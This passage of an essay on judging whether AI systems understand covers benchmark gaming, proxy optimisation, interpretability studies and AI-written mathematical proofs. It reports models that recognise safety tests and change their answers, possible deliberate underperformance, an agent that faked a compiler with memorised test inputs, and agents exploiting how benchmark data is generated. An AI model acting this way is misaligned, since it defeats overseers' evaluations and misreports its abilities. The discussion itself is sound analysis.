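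Companies can also choose favourable test conditions. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026), Marie describes a week in September 2026 when Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. The published scores put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 at agentic coding, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie doubts this ranking because companies often publish such scores with very little detail about the prompts, tools and number of attempts. Two scores on the same benchmark may therefore come from tests run under different conditions.

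### Models that recognise a test

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut emissions only while they ran. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that developers could build AI systems that similarly behave differently when they detect a test, and that models could learn to do this without anyone intending it.

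Some models already behave differently when they recognise a test. Neo Research, an evaluation lab in Singapore, placed models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of recognising the test and adjusting its responses, and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39%.

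A system's ability to recognise that it is being tested matters more for tests of how it will behave than for tests of what it understands. It can change its behaviour when it notices a test, but noticing doesn't help it solve a problem it doesn't understand. Recognising the specific test helps more if the answer is well known. For example, psychologists often test whether children grasp that other people can have false beliefs by telling them about a girl whose marble someone moves while she is away. A model that recognises the story can give the expected answer without working out what the girl believes. A model could also do badly on purpose, so a low score would not prove a lack of understanding.

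### Made-up languages

Researchers can write questions that penalise answers based on familiar patterns, instead of hiding questions. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test a strong version of the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", which holds that their output reflects only fairly superficial regularities, such as which words tend to occur together. The team described fragments of made-up languages to five models without giving examples of correct output, and each model did each task 50 times. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for strings from the prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

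In one set of tasks, a model had to write:

- an ordinary English story;
- an ordinary English story, after reading a list of letter pairs that are rare in English;
- a story in a new language built from those pairs.

If models just repeated what was in the prompt, their stories would contain similar numbers of rare letter pairs in the second and third cases. Rare pairs typically made up 0% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's stories in the first case, 0.2% in the second and 57% in the third. Two other models reached 63% and 71% in the third case. Llama, a base model, barely used the pairs even when told to.

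Another set of tasks required a second, irrelevant verb. All five models produced one, and they chose less closely related verbs when the instructions stressed that the two should be unrelated. In the hardest task, some models produced the correct translation exactly, even though it shared no characters with the prompt.

The story task by itself is weak evidence of abstraction, since a model only needs to learn that "write in this language" means "copy from this list". The exact translations are harder to explain this way, because the model had to combine several unfamiliar rules. Zimmerman and colleagues present their results as proof that some abstraction exists, not as evidence of human-like understanding. They also found that mere exposure to the rare pairs had some effect on every model, so superficial patterns still influenced the output.

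On most questions in ordinary benchmarks, the answer that follows from the meaning is also the one that familiar word patterns favour, so a right answer doesn't show which of the two the model relied on. A test in a made-up language puts meaning and familiar word patterns in conflict. It could lose that advantage if developers trained models on thousands of made-up languages, unless the training taught the models to follow unfamiliar rules in general. If it did teach them that, optimising for the test would have produced the ability it was meant to measure.

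### When optimisation produces understanding

The possibility that training for a test creates real ability leads to an argument against treating every optimised score with suspicion:

1. A broad enough test has far more possible questions than a system can store answers to.
2. A compact rule that captures how the subject works can answer them all.
3. Training favours a solution that does well and fits within the system's limits.
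4. So training hard on such a test will tend to produce a system that uses the rule.

There are nearly 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a model with a trillion weights would need to store almost 100 million sums per weight to memorise every answer. If it adds new pairs reliably, it must use some procedure for addition. Zimmerman and colleagues similarly suggest that abstractions may emerge because they are useful compressions for predicting text.

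The first premise fails on a narrow test, because a short table like LOOK-UP's can pass it. In 2026, a coding agent that was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine to run, instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

The second premise fails for subjects with little structure. No compact rule gives the capital of every country, so a system has to store the list. It also matters which rule is the most compact. *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (Database Architects, 2026) describes GenDB-V, a database system written by AI agents. Its makers reported that it ran a standard set of queries 22 to 61 times faster than leading systems. One of those systems, Umbra, takes about 540 milliseconds to run all the queries, and reading the data from memory would alone take about 280 milliseconds. A 22-fold improvement is therefore impossible unless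 the system avoids most of the work.

GenDB-V avoids it partly by preparing data structures for each query in advance. In another mode, the agents wrote code that relies on their knowledge of the program that generates the test data. Customer number k, for example, is always in row k − 1, so the system can go straight to the right row instead of searching. This rule is more efficient than a table, but it describes how the benchmark's data is generated, not how to search a database.

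The third premise is about how training works, and the evidence for it is mixed. In the random-label experiment that Freeborn describes, the networks could have memorised the real labels too, but they learned patterns instead. Training can therefore favour rules even when a system has the capacity to memorise the answers. But the rule may be only approximately right. For example, if most tokens in a model's training poems happen to be one syllable long, counting tokens is a compact way to recognise a haiku and will usually work.

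The argument that optimising for a test produces understanding is strongest when the test draws new questions from the whole subject, the subject has real regularities, and shortcuts fail often enough to lower the score. A single benchmark with fixed questions rarely meets these conditions. Good results on questions written after training, with different formats and difficulties, are much better evidence that optimisation produced understanding.

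### What the measure leaves out

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that, under plausible conditions, maximising a proxy that leaves out something important eventually makes things worse. His example has two goods, x and y, whose total value is x + y. Limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. The best choice is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who measures and maximises only x ends up with about 4.25 of x and none of y. This leaves her worse off if she started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but slightly better off if she started with 2 of each, a total of 4.

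Neth builds on a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that everything a proxy leaves out eventually falls to its minimum. To conclude that this is harmful, he adds the condition that lowering at least one neglected feature from its current level to its minimum would make things worse overall than they are today. This condition seems reasonable for a test of understanding, since few people would give up all of a system's ability to handle unfamiliar questions to make it better at the kinds on the test.

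But the theorem assumes that x and y compete for resources, so that every gain in one makes the other harder to achieve. The compact-rule argument concerns the opposite case, in which understanding makes a high score easier to achieve. A student who understands where a formula comes from doesn't have to memorise each variation of it. Neth's pessimism is justified once better understanding stops raising the score and only tricks can raise it further. His theorem concerns the long run, so it doesn't predict when that will happen.

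He considers several remedies, including switching to a new proxy, using several at once, and stopping optimisation when things get worse. To stop in time, a developer must know whether understanding is rising or falling, even if she can't measure how much there is. She therefore needs evidence from tests she hasn't been optimising for, such as questions she has kept from the training team.

Proxies that leave out less would help, but they are often harder to use. Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* that a proxy's legibility (how easy it is to read and act on) trades off against its fidelity (how well it tracks what matters). Their example is the Eyes Test, in which people judge feelings from 36 pictures of eyes. Psychologists usually treat the number of right answers as a measure of social ability. But several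 studies found that the items don't fit a single underlying ability well, and in a meta-analysis, half the estimates of how consistently the items measure the same thing fell below the conventional standard. Researchers still use the total to compare different populations.

Researchers keep the evidence that is easy to report and drop the rest, which makes the proxy easier to game. Higgins and colleagues call this "proxy pruning". A measure can be both easy to report and faithful, as when a computer-checked proof gives a pass or fail that reliably shows whether the conclusion follows from the steps given. But the trade-off between the two is a real problem for understanding, which shows up in many ways that don't fit into one number. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* therefore recommends publishing several measures side by side instead of combining them, and suggests retiring benchmarks after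 a set date unless someone validates them again. Separate measures help only if they have different weaknesses, and even together they miss any aspect of understanding that none of them measures.

### When the test changes the concept

Goodhart's law assumes that the goal stays fixed while the measure becomes a worse guide to it. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that the goal can change too. A test relies on some theory of the capability it measures. Developers design systems that do well on the test, their success seems to confirm the theory, and people gradually come to define the capability as whatever the test can detect. The same problem would arise in a school where "good at history" came to mean "good at remembering dates", even if no pupil cheated.

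His remedy is to work out what mechanism the claimed capability requires, then check whether the proposed test can tell systems with that mechanism from those without it. He applies this to a 2026 proposal for machines that learn by themselves from the world. The proposal's objection to current AI is that people manage its learning from outside. But he argues that the proposal's tests measure outcomes, such as how many attempts a system needs to reach a set standard. A system that corrects itself through feedback could get the same result as one that only imitates such learning.

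The danger he describes is plausible. MMLU, for example, stands for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, so anyone who reports an MMLU score is reporting a score on something called understanding. But an audit of one proposal doesn't establish that benchmarks have changed what researchers mean by a capability. That would require evidence of how they used a word such as "understanding" before and after a benchmark became popular. Changing a concept to fit a measurement can also be progress, as when physicists used thermometers and other instruments to distinguish temperature from heat.

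Kalaitzidis's remedy also depends on an account of understanding. If a system with the wrong mechanism passed a test, an ability theorist would object to the test only if the system then failed elsewhere. Kalaitzidis accepts a similar standard for his own method, which he says should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions at least as well as tests designed his way.

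### Gaming the feeling of understanding

Developers optimise for something close to the first-person experience of seeing why something is so, which means Goodhart's law can apply to that experience even though it can't leak as a benchmark can. Post-training rewards answers that human raters prefer, and a rater who reads two explanations of a proof may well prefer the one that makes her feel she understands it. Because people mistake fluency for insight, a model could learn to produce that feeling with simple words and familiar comparisons, even when the explanation skips the difficult step.

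Developers often train an automatic judge to imitate the raters, which adds another proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could go wrong. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. The judge may learn to reward length, and a model trained to score well with the judge will then write longer answers that are no better. Readers may also find a long explanation more satisfying than a short one that makes the same point.

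The formula for test scores also applies to a reader's feeling that she understands. Let s be the strength of that feeling, U her actual understanding, and N the part of the feeling that comes from fluency alone. The feeling is a fair guide to understanding if explanations vary little in fluency. But if some writers or models are much better than others at producing the feeling without the understanding, N varies more, so v rises and the feeling is weaker evidence.

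Researchers could test whether post-training has this effect by having readers rate how well they understood explanations from successive stages of a model's training, then giving them problems that require adapting those explanations. If the ratings rose from stage to stage while performance on the problems stayed the same, training would be improving readers' feeling of understanding without improving their understanding.

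A mathematician who works through a proof alone is in a better position to judge whether she understands it than someone reading a polished explanation, because nobody has designed the page to please her. She can still mislead herself by rereading it until every line looks familiar. The reader of the explanation can test their understanding by putting it away and trying to prove the theorem with one premise changed.

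## What a model's internal workings add

After training on poem B, the imaginary haiku model that counts tokens gives the same three answers as one that counts syllables. An examiner could keep searching for a poem on which the two models give different answers, or she could look inside the model to see which quantity it computes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do the latter with real neural networks, working out how a network turns its input into its output. They have better access to a network than any neuroscientist has to a brain, because they can record every activation, change some and run the same text again.

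### Probes, interventions and circuits

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the fact that a text is about a politician. She runs it on texts that mention politicians and texts that don't, records the activations at one layer, and trains a probe to tell the two sets apart. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes w · x + b, where x is the list of activations and the weights w and the number b are learned in training. It classifies a text as mentioning a politician when the result is above zero.

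If the probe also works on new texts, the activations contain information that separates the two sets, but it may not be the information she had in mind. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a badly chosen second set could leave her with a probe that detects people or politics instead. The model may also not use the information the probe finds. Rubin and colleagues' probe beat chance even on a network with random weights.

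Researchers test whether a model uses a pattern of activity by strengthening it (steering) or removing it (ablation) and checking whether the output changes as the pattern's supposed meaning predicts. This is much better evidence of use than the pattern's presence alone. But an intervention can push activations to values they never reach in ordinary use, so the pattern's effect on the output during the test may differ from its normal effect.

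Circuit tracing links such patterns into a chain from input to output. One of the simplest known circuits, the induction head, completes a name that has already appeared in the text. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier, one component has marked "Jordan" as the token that follows "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, a component in a later layer finds the marked token and raises the probability that "Jordan" comes next. The circuit works just as well on random tokens, so it doesn't depend on having memorised the name. A traced circuit explains how the model reached its answer on the prompts that researchers studied, but the model may reach its answer another way on other prompts.

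### A board that nobody showed the model

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model on transcripts of Othello, which they chose because it is simpler than chess but still has far too many possible games to memorise. Two players place discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line between two of their own. The model received only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", and never the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce legal moves, even in games with an opening that had been kept out of the training data.

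The list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square, because discs keep flipping. Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, but probes built as small neural networks had error rates as low as 1.7%. The researchers then changed the activations so that a black disc became a white one, and the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

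Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who compares finding the board in a model's activity to finding jet streams in a climate model. No variable in the climate model stands for a jet stream, yet a well-informed classifier could detect jet streams from its activity, and nobody would say the climate model understands them. Similarly, the complex probes, rather than the model, may have constructed the board from scattered information.

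Nanda and colleagues answered much of this worry in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They guessed that the model labels discs "mine" and "yours" relative to the player about to move. Linear probes for those labels recovered the whole board almost perfectly. Linear probes for black and white had failed because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a single weighted sum can't account for that switch. Because a linear probe can compute so little, the model must have done most of the organising.

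Beckmann and Queloz add that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, so a plot of them looks like the board. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, because Li and colleagues found traces of a board even with probes trained on random projections of the moves, and nobody has shown that the model uses the layout. The interventions are the best reply to the sceptic because they changed the model's moves in the way a change to the board would.

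But the model uses methods other than the board. Later work found that it has many narrow rules, including one that updates certain squares only when someone plays A4 with particular neighbours occupied. The model also seems to rely less on its board in the last few moves of a game, when simpler shortcuts are enough. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) did find similar boards in newer and larger language models with different designs.

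### A map that looked impossible

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, judged models trained on taxi routes much less favourably. The training data were turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets in the study's map. Given a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, the models predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time.

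A high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence that a program tracks the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because the columns don't fill until near the end.

The researchers therefore tested longer sequences. Two routes to the same intersection should allow the same continuations, and two routes to different intersections should eventually allow different ones. The models often failed these tests. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Forced detours also made the models' navigation break down.

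Chen and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' Othello study as evidence that a model had the right internal picture of its world, and Vafa and colleagues' taxi study as a challenge to that idea. But Li and colleagues examined their model's internal workings, while Vafa and colleagues judged theirs mainly by the routes it produced, though they also noticed that the taxi's current location seemed to be readable from the activations.

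*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines the activations of the most accurate taxi model, which had learned from random walks through the city. For 99.6% of intersections, the researchers could tell from the activations with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. They also changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to the destination and checked whether the model's next turn would reach the destination from there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. One success per intersection is a lenient standard, but it shows that the model can use these representations.

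The evidence for the streets was less clear. The team inserted the representation of an intersection into the model's activations, gave the model a turn and looked for the intersection whose activity increased most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. Beckmann and colleagues call the map "highly faithful", which fits the intersections better than the streets.

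A model with a good map can still produce impossible routes if it represents the taxi's position incorrectly. The model stores intersections as overlapping patterns (superposition), so activity for one intersection spills over into others. If the signal for the true position is weak, a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the model may output a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The signal was weakest late in rides that were still far from their destination. Such cases made up 0.1% of situations in ordinary data but 5.4% in the team's version of the original test.

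| Test | Result from outside | Could researchers read the taxi's position from the activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Long rides between distant points | 8.5% of rides included an illegal turn | Yes, with 99% accuracy |
| Two routes to the same intersection | 94 of 146 pairs failed | Yes, for all 146 pairs |
| The same test with the destination moved further away | Score fell from 0.983 to 0.167 | Yes, in 99.8% of conditions |

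To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues cleared the stray activity just before illegal turns. This removed between 63% and 90% of the probability of an illegal turn, depending on the type of failure. As controls, they used edits of the same size in random directions.

So the failed tests were poor evidence that the model lacked a map, though they remain good evidence that it can't navigate reliably. Vafa and colleagues say a model recovers a map if it can generate all the legal routes and no others. By that definition, this model hasn't recovered the map of Manhattan, whatever is found inside it. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode could still disagree about the taxi model, but the internal study gives them both a prediction of when it will go wrong, which an overall failure rate doesn't provide.

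A separate mechanism in the model encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the taxi still makes legal turns but rarely reaches distant destinations. Asking only whether the model has a map is therefore too coarse, because the map, the tracking of position and the encoding of direction can each work or fail independently.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to build a positive case. They assume that understanding consists in grasping connections and divide it into three tiers by what the system connects.

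A system has conceptual understanding when it connects the different appearances of one thing. The main example is a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, in other languages and in pictures. Researchers at Anthropic found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. The pattern reached its strongest values only for this bridge. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude what its own physical form was, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

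A model has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects things into facts. Some facts are fixed in its weights, such as which sport Michael Jordan played. Others change as the text goes on, and the main evidence offered that models track these is a model's internal representation of an Othello board.

The top tier is principled understanding, which connects many facts through one rule. Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny model to add numbers modulo 113, where numbers wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. At first the model got the training sums right and new sums mostly wrong, as it would if it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

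The researchers worked out what it had learned. The model turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, for five different whole numbers k. It adds angles with the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, and gives each possible answer c a score that is roughly

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), added up over the five values of k.

Each cosine is 1 when c is the right answer. For k = 1, the wrong answers on either side get 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish them reliably. For k = 40, those neighbours get about −0.6, but some other wrong answers get 0.998. Only the right answer gets 1 for every k, so it has the largest sum.

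At several points in training, the researchers tested the model with this circuit removed, and separately with only the circuit left. They found that the circuit had formed before accuracy on new sums jumped. Accuracy jumped as the model lost the sums it had memorised. It lost them because the training method penalised large weights, and the circuit needed smaller weights than memorisation did.

The network trained on addition modulo 113 is one of the clearest cases of a network replacing a table with a rule, and it is hard to deny that it has something LOOK-UP lacks. By Woodward's test, how much it understands depends on how well it can work out what would happen if things had been different. It can compute how the answer changes when either number changes, but not what the answer would be with a modulus of 114, because 113 is built into its weights and no input refers to the modulus. Any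 understanding it has is therefore limited to addition modulo 113.

### How the machine differs from a person

Most of the mechanisms researchers find in large models are less tidy. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the answer as about 92, another computes its last digit, 5, and a third computes its last two digits, 95. Their combined output is 95. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, ranging from recitation and crude shortcuts to real rules, which run at the same time with little central control. In their view, people differ because they can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a few principles that explain a lot. We trust people who understand something to handle new cases because they have this drive to find principles.

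This contrast between models and people probably overstates how well people reason. In one of Beckmann and Queloz's examples, models are less willing to accept a valid argument if its premises are silly, such as "all apples are vegetations". Psychologists have long known that people also judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely on shortcuts too, so the contrast, like their comparison with a jury, lacks a human baseline.

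They also contrast "crystallised" understanding, which training has fixed in the weights, with "fluid" understanding, the ability to find a new rule on the spot. They cite the ARC grid puzzles as a sign that models are weak at fluid understanding. Beger and colleagues' tests suggest that this weakness has shrunk but not disappeared.

### Whether mechanism settles what behaviour leaves open

A model that has memorised sums can't be told apart by its behaviour from one that adds, on sums that both get right, but the circuit for modular addition does distinguish them. This doesn't show that examining a model's internal workings closely enough would settle every dispute about whether it understands something.

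The usual worry is that a model may not use the information decoded from it. Interventions are good evidence that it does for the Othello board and the taxi's position. However, they have to cover the conditions that matter, because a model that uses its board representation on move 20 may have switched to shortcuts by move 55.

Mechanisms that run side by side are harder to deal with. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logic of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content often outweigh it. Someone who found only the logical circuit would overrate the model's reasoning. One can measure each mechanism's contribution by removing them in turn, as Nanda and colleagues did, but their model had a single layer and performed a single task. A cruder method for larger models separates weights that matter across many inputs from weights that matter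 for only a few. Removing the second group suppressed word-for-word recitation and recall of facts but largely spared logical reasoning. This is encouraging evidence that memory and reasoning are partly separate in these models, but it doesn't show which of them produced a particular answer.

Researchers may also see the patterns they want to see. They often name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and people easily find themes in such texts. Sparse autoencoders have even produced apparently interpretable features from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The best protection is to test a prediction that could fail, for example that changing a feature will alter the answer in a specified way on new texts.

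Specialists disagree even about the basics. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. The most famous example was a unit in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He attributes this evidence mostly to ordinary design faults and weak tools, and reports that with better designs, 99–100% of the units in that model's last layer are easy to interpret. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the work but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished designs.

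The taxi model seems to support both sides a little. Its patterns for different intersections overlap and interfere, but intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so a small error is often harmless. The Othello and taxi results don't depend on who is right about units, because the researchers could check their readings against the true board and the true street map. Nobody has a comparable reference for checking what a large model represents about a subject like contract law.

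Even if all these problems were solved and researchers had a complete, correct description of what happens inside a model, they would still have to decide which mechanisms count as understanding. Beckmann and Queloz can call the addition circuit principled understanding because they assume that understanding is a matter of connections. Searle would regard the same circuit as just a program, and a pure ability theorist would say that it only explains the scores.

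Internal evidence is still useful because it can show whether a given model meets a definition of comprehension. The addition circuit, for example, plainly meets Freeborn's conditions. The taxi model has the regularities but does not predict reliably on long rides.

### How far a complete account has got

Complete descriptions of a model's internal workings exist only for very small networks. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand large models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason for the urgency is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude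 models at solving problems this way, so its written steps reveal less about how it reached an answer.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

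Tools that translate a model's activity into words have made more progress. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. One copy turns activations into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the more information the text must have preserved. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Other methods supported the finding.

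The training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so a text can mix invented details with useful ones. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but that they aren't reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they present the result as preliminary.

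The change of priorities is a drawback for studying comprehension. A monitor that detects when a model is thinking about a test is useful even if it misses most of the model's other processing. But judging whether a model understood a proof requires knowing which concepts its reasoning depended on, and a list of active concepts doesn't show that. "Premise 2" might be active because the model used the premise or because it had just read it. Interventions could help here too. For example, researchers could alter the representation of one premise and check whether the model stops accepting exactly the steps that depend on it.

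### Inside the model and the first person

Internal evidence can seem close to a first-person view, but the sentences that the translation tools produce are not reports from the model under study. A second network writes them, and its training rewards it for helping to rebuild a list of numbers. The resemblance comes partly from how these sentences read, which is like someone thinking aloud, and partly from Anthropic's description of a "mental workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts absent from its output. A brain scanner could likewise print "she sees why the proof works", and be accurate, without the woman reporting anything.

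Evidence about a model's internal workings can be used to check its answers and reports, as the concept-injection experiments did for reports. It can also support conclusions about untried cases, as a person's own insight does. Someone who sees why a proof works can tell that the theorem holds in cases she has never tried, and researchers who know how the addition circuit works can likewise see why it gets new sums right. They could check all 113 × 113 = 12,769 of that circuit's possible sums, but nobody could check every addition of ten-digit numbers. For those, a known mechanism would support a conclusion about all the sums that no set of test questions could.

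In that case, the researchers see why the cosines single out the right answer, but nothing in the circuit indicates that the model does. If first-person understanding includes an experience, a probe could detect that experience only after researchers had established which mechanisms accompany it. That would require trustworthy reports, which language models don't yet provide, so findings about a model's internal workings remain third-person evidence.

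## What is lost when only results are checked

The researchers who reverse-engineered the modular-addition circuit learned why its answers are right. A computer had already confirmed that OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture was correct when it reached outside mathematicians in October 2026, but they still had to find out why it worked.

Waves can focus very sharply for a moment, like the flickering bright lines that sunlight makes on the floor of a swimming pool. In 1991, Christopher Sogge conjectured that they can't stay that sharp for long, so the focusing at a typical moment is much milder than at the worst one. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI had an AI-written proof for every dimension on 18 October and a version in the proof-checking language Lean the next day. The company contacted outside experts only after that, and published both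 versions on 26 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published the same day, calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that people still have to convert into scientific understanding.

### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the aim as eliminating mistakes by removing the need for expertise and persuasion.

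Lean treats a statement as a specification and a proof as an object that has to meet it. For example, a number is even if it is twice some whole number, so a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even has to supply, for any even a and b, a whole number whose double is a + b. If a = 2k and b = 2m, the proof supplies k + m. Lean then checks that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which follows from a rule it already has. A small program called the kernel checks every step this way, down to the axioms, and accepts or rejects the whole proof regardless of who wrote it.

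Someone can therefore run the kernel on a thousand-page proof and learn that the theorem is true without reading a line. Like the person with the opaque proof, she is then sure of the conclusion but can't see how it follows.

When only correctness matters, computers now do better than human readers. Quanta Magazine reports that the startup Axiom Math used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood. In the process, the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

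Lean can't check that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0. A careless translation of a conjecture could be much easier to prove than the original, and Lean would still certify the proof. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, 42% of them with complete Lean proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking a statement takes far less work than reading its proof, but only someone who understands the subject can do it.

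### What a solved problem used to show

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object to companies using them as a benchmark. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal, which is conceptual understanding and insight.

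They don't set out in steps why a solved problem was once a good proxy, but their account suggests this argument:

1. A problem usually becomes famous because known methods have failed on it, so solving it takes a new idea.
2. When a person solves it, at least one person has that idea.
3. Colleagues accept the solution only after they have followed it, so the idea spreads.
4. A solved problem is therefore a good sign that mathematicians understand something new.

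When an AI system finds a proof and the proof assistant Lean checks it, no person needs to have had the idea or followed the argument. Automating only the discovery or only the checking would have done less damage. If referees still had to read a machine's proof before anyone believed it, for example, they would have to understand it.

Two difficult proofs show how much used to depend on other mathematicians following the argument. Shinichi Mochizuki published what he says is a proof of the ABC conjecture, a central problem about whole numbers. Cohn points out in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand it, and that it has had little of the impact one would hope for. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta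 Magazine reports that a formal version passed verification in November 2026, so mathematicians can now rely on the result even if they never read those pages.

The signatories call a solution to a famous problem a "certain sign" of new insights, which is too strong. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five others. In 1966 a computer search found a counterexample, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone can confirm it with a calculator, but it explains nothing. Such cases were exceptions, though, and they are also a minority of OpenAI's October results. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372.

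Goodhart's law partly explains why solving famous problems has become a weaker proxy for understanding, since companies now compete to solve them. But the proxy would have weakened even without this competition, because it relied on the solver being human.

Mathematicians had also been pursuing the proxy themselves. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), M. Levent Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but notes that departments count papers and journals compete for results. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), writing as head of the French Mathematical Society, similarly admits that mathematicians watched, amused or even flattered, as a foundation put dollar prizes on a short list of problems.

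### Whose understanding is missing

A correct proof alone may not show that the AI understands the mathematics. It may also leave people without the understanding they would have gained by finding the proof themselves. Either problem can occur without the other, though critics often conflate them. An AI system might understand its proof perfectly but write it up so badly that nobody learns anything. Conversely, people can learn from something that has no understanding, as the teenage Carl Friedrich Gauss did when he studied printed tables and guessed how quickly primes thin out.

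The declaration is about people's understanding. Its signatories worry about students, about the slow work of turning a new result into a textbook chapter, and about losing the "human transmission chain" between mathematicians. These worries could remain even if someone proved that the AI understands its proofs. In *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, Srivastava (2026) is explicit that, whether or not a machine understands a proof, his own understanding doesn't come with it, since each mind has to rebuild that understanding for itself.

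A proof of an open problem is better evidence of the AI's understanding than most benchmark scores. The model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had. Blind search won't find a long proof either, because there are far too many possible sequences of steps, just as there are too many conversations for Block's machine to store. Something in the model must be steering it towards promising steps.

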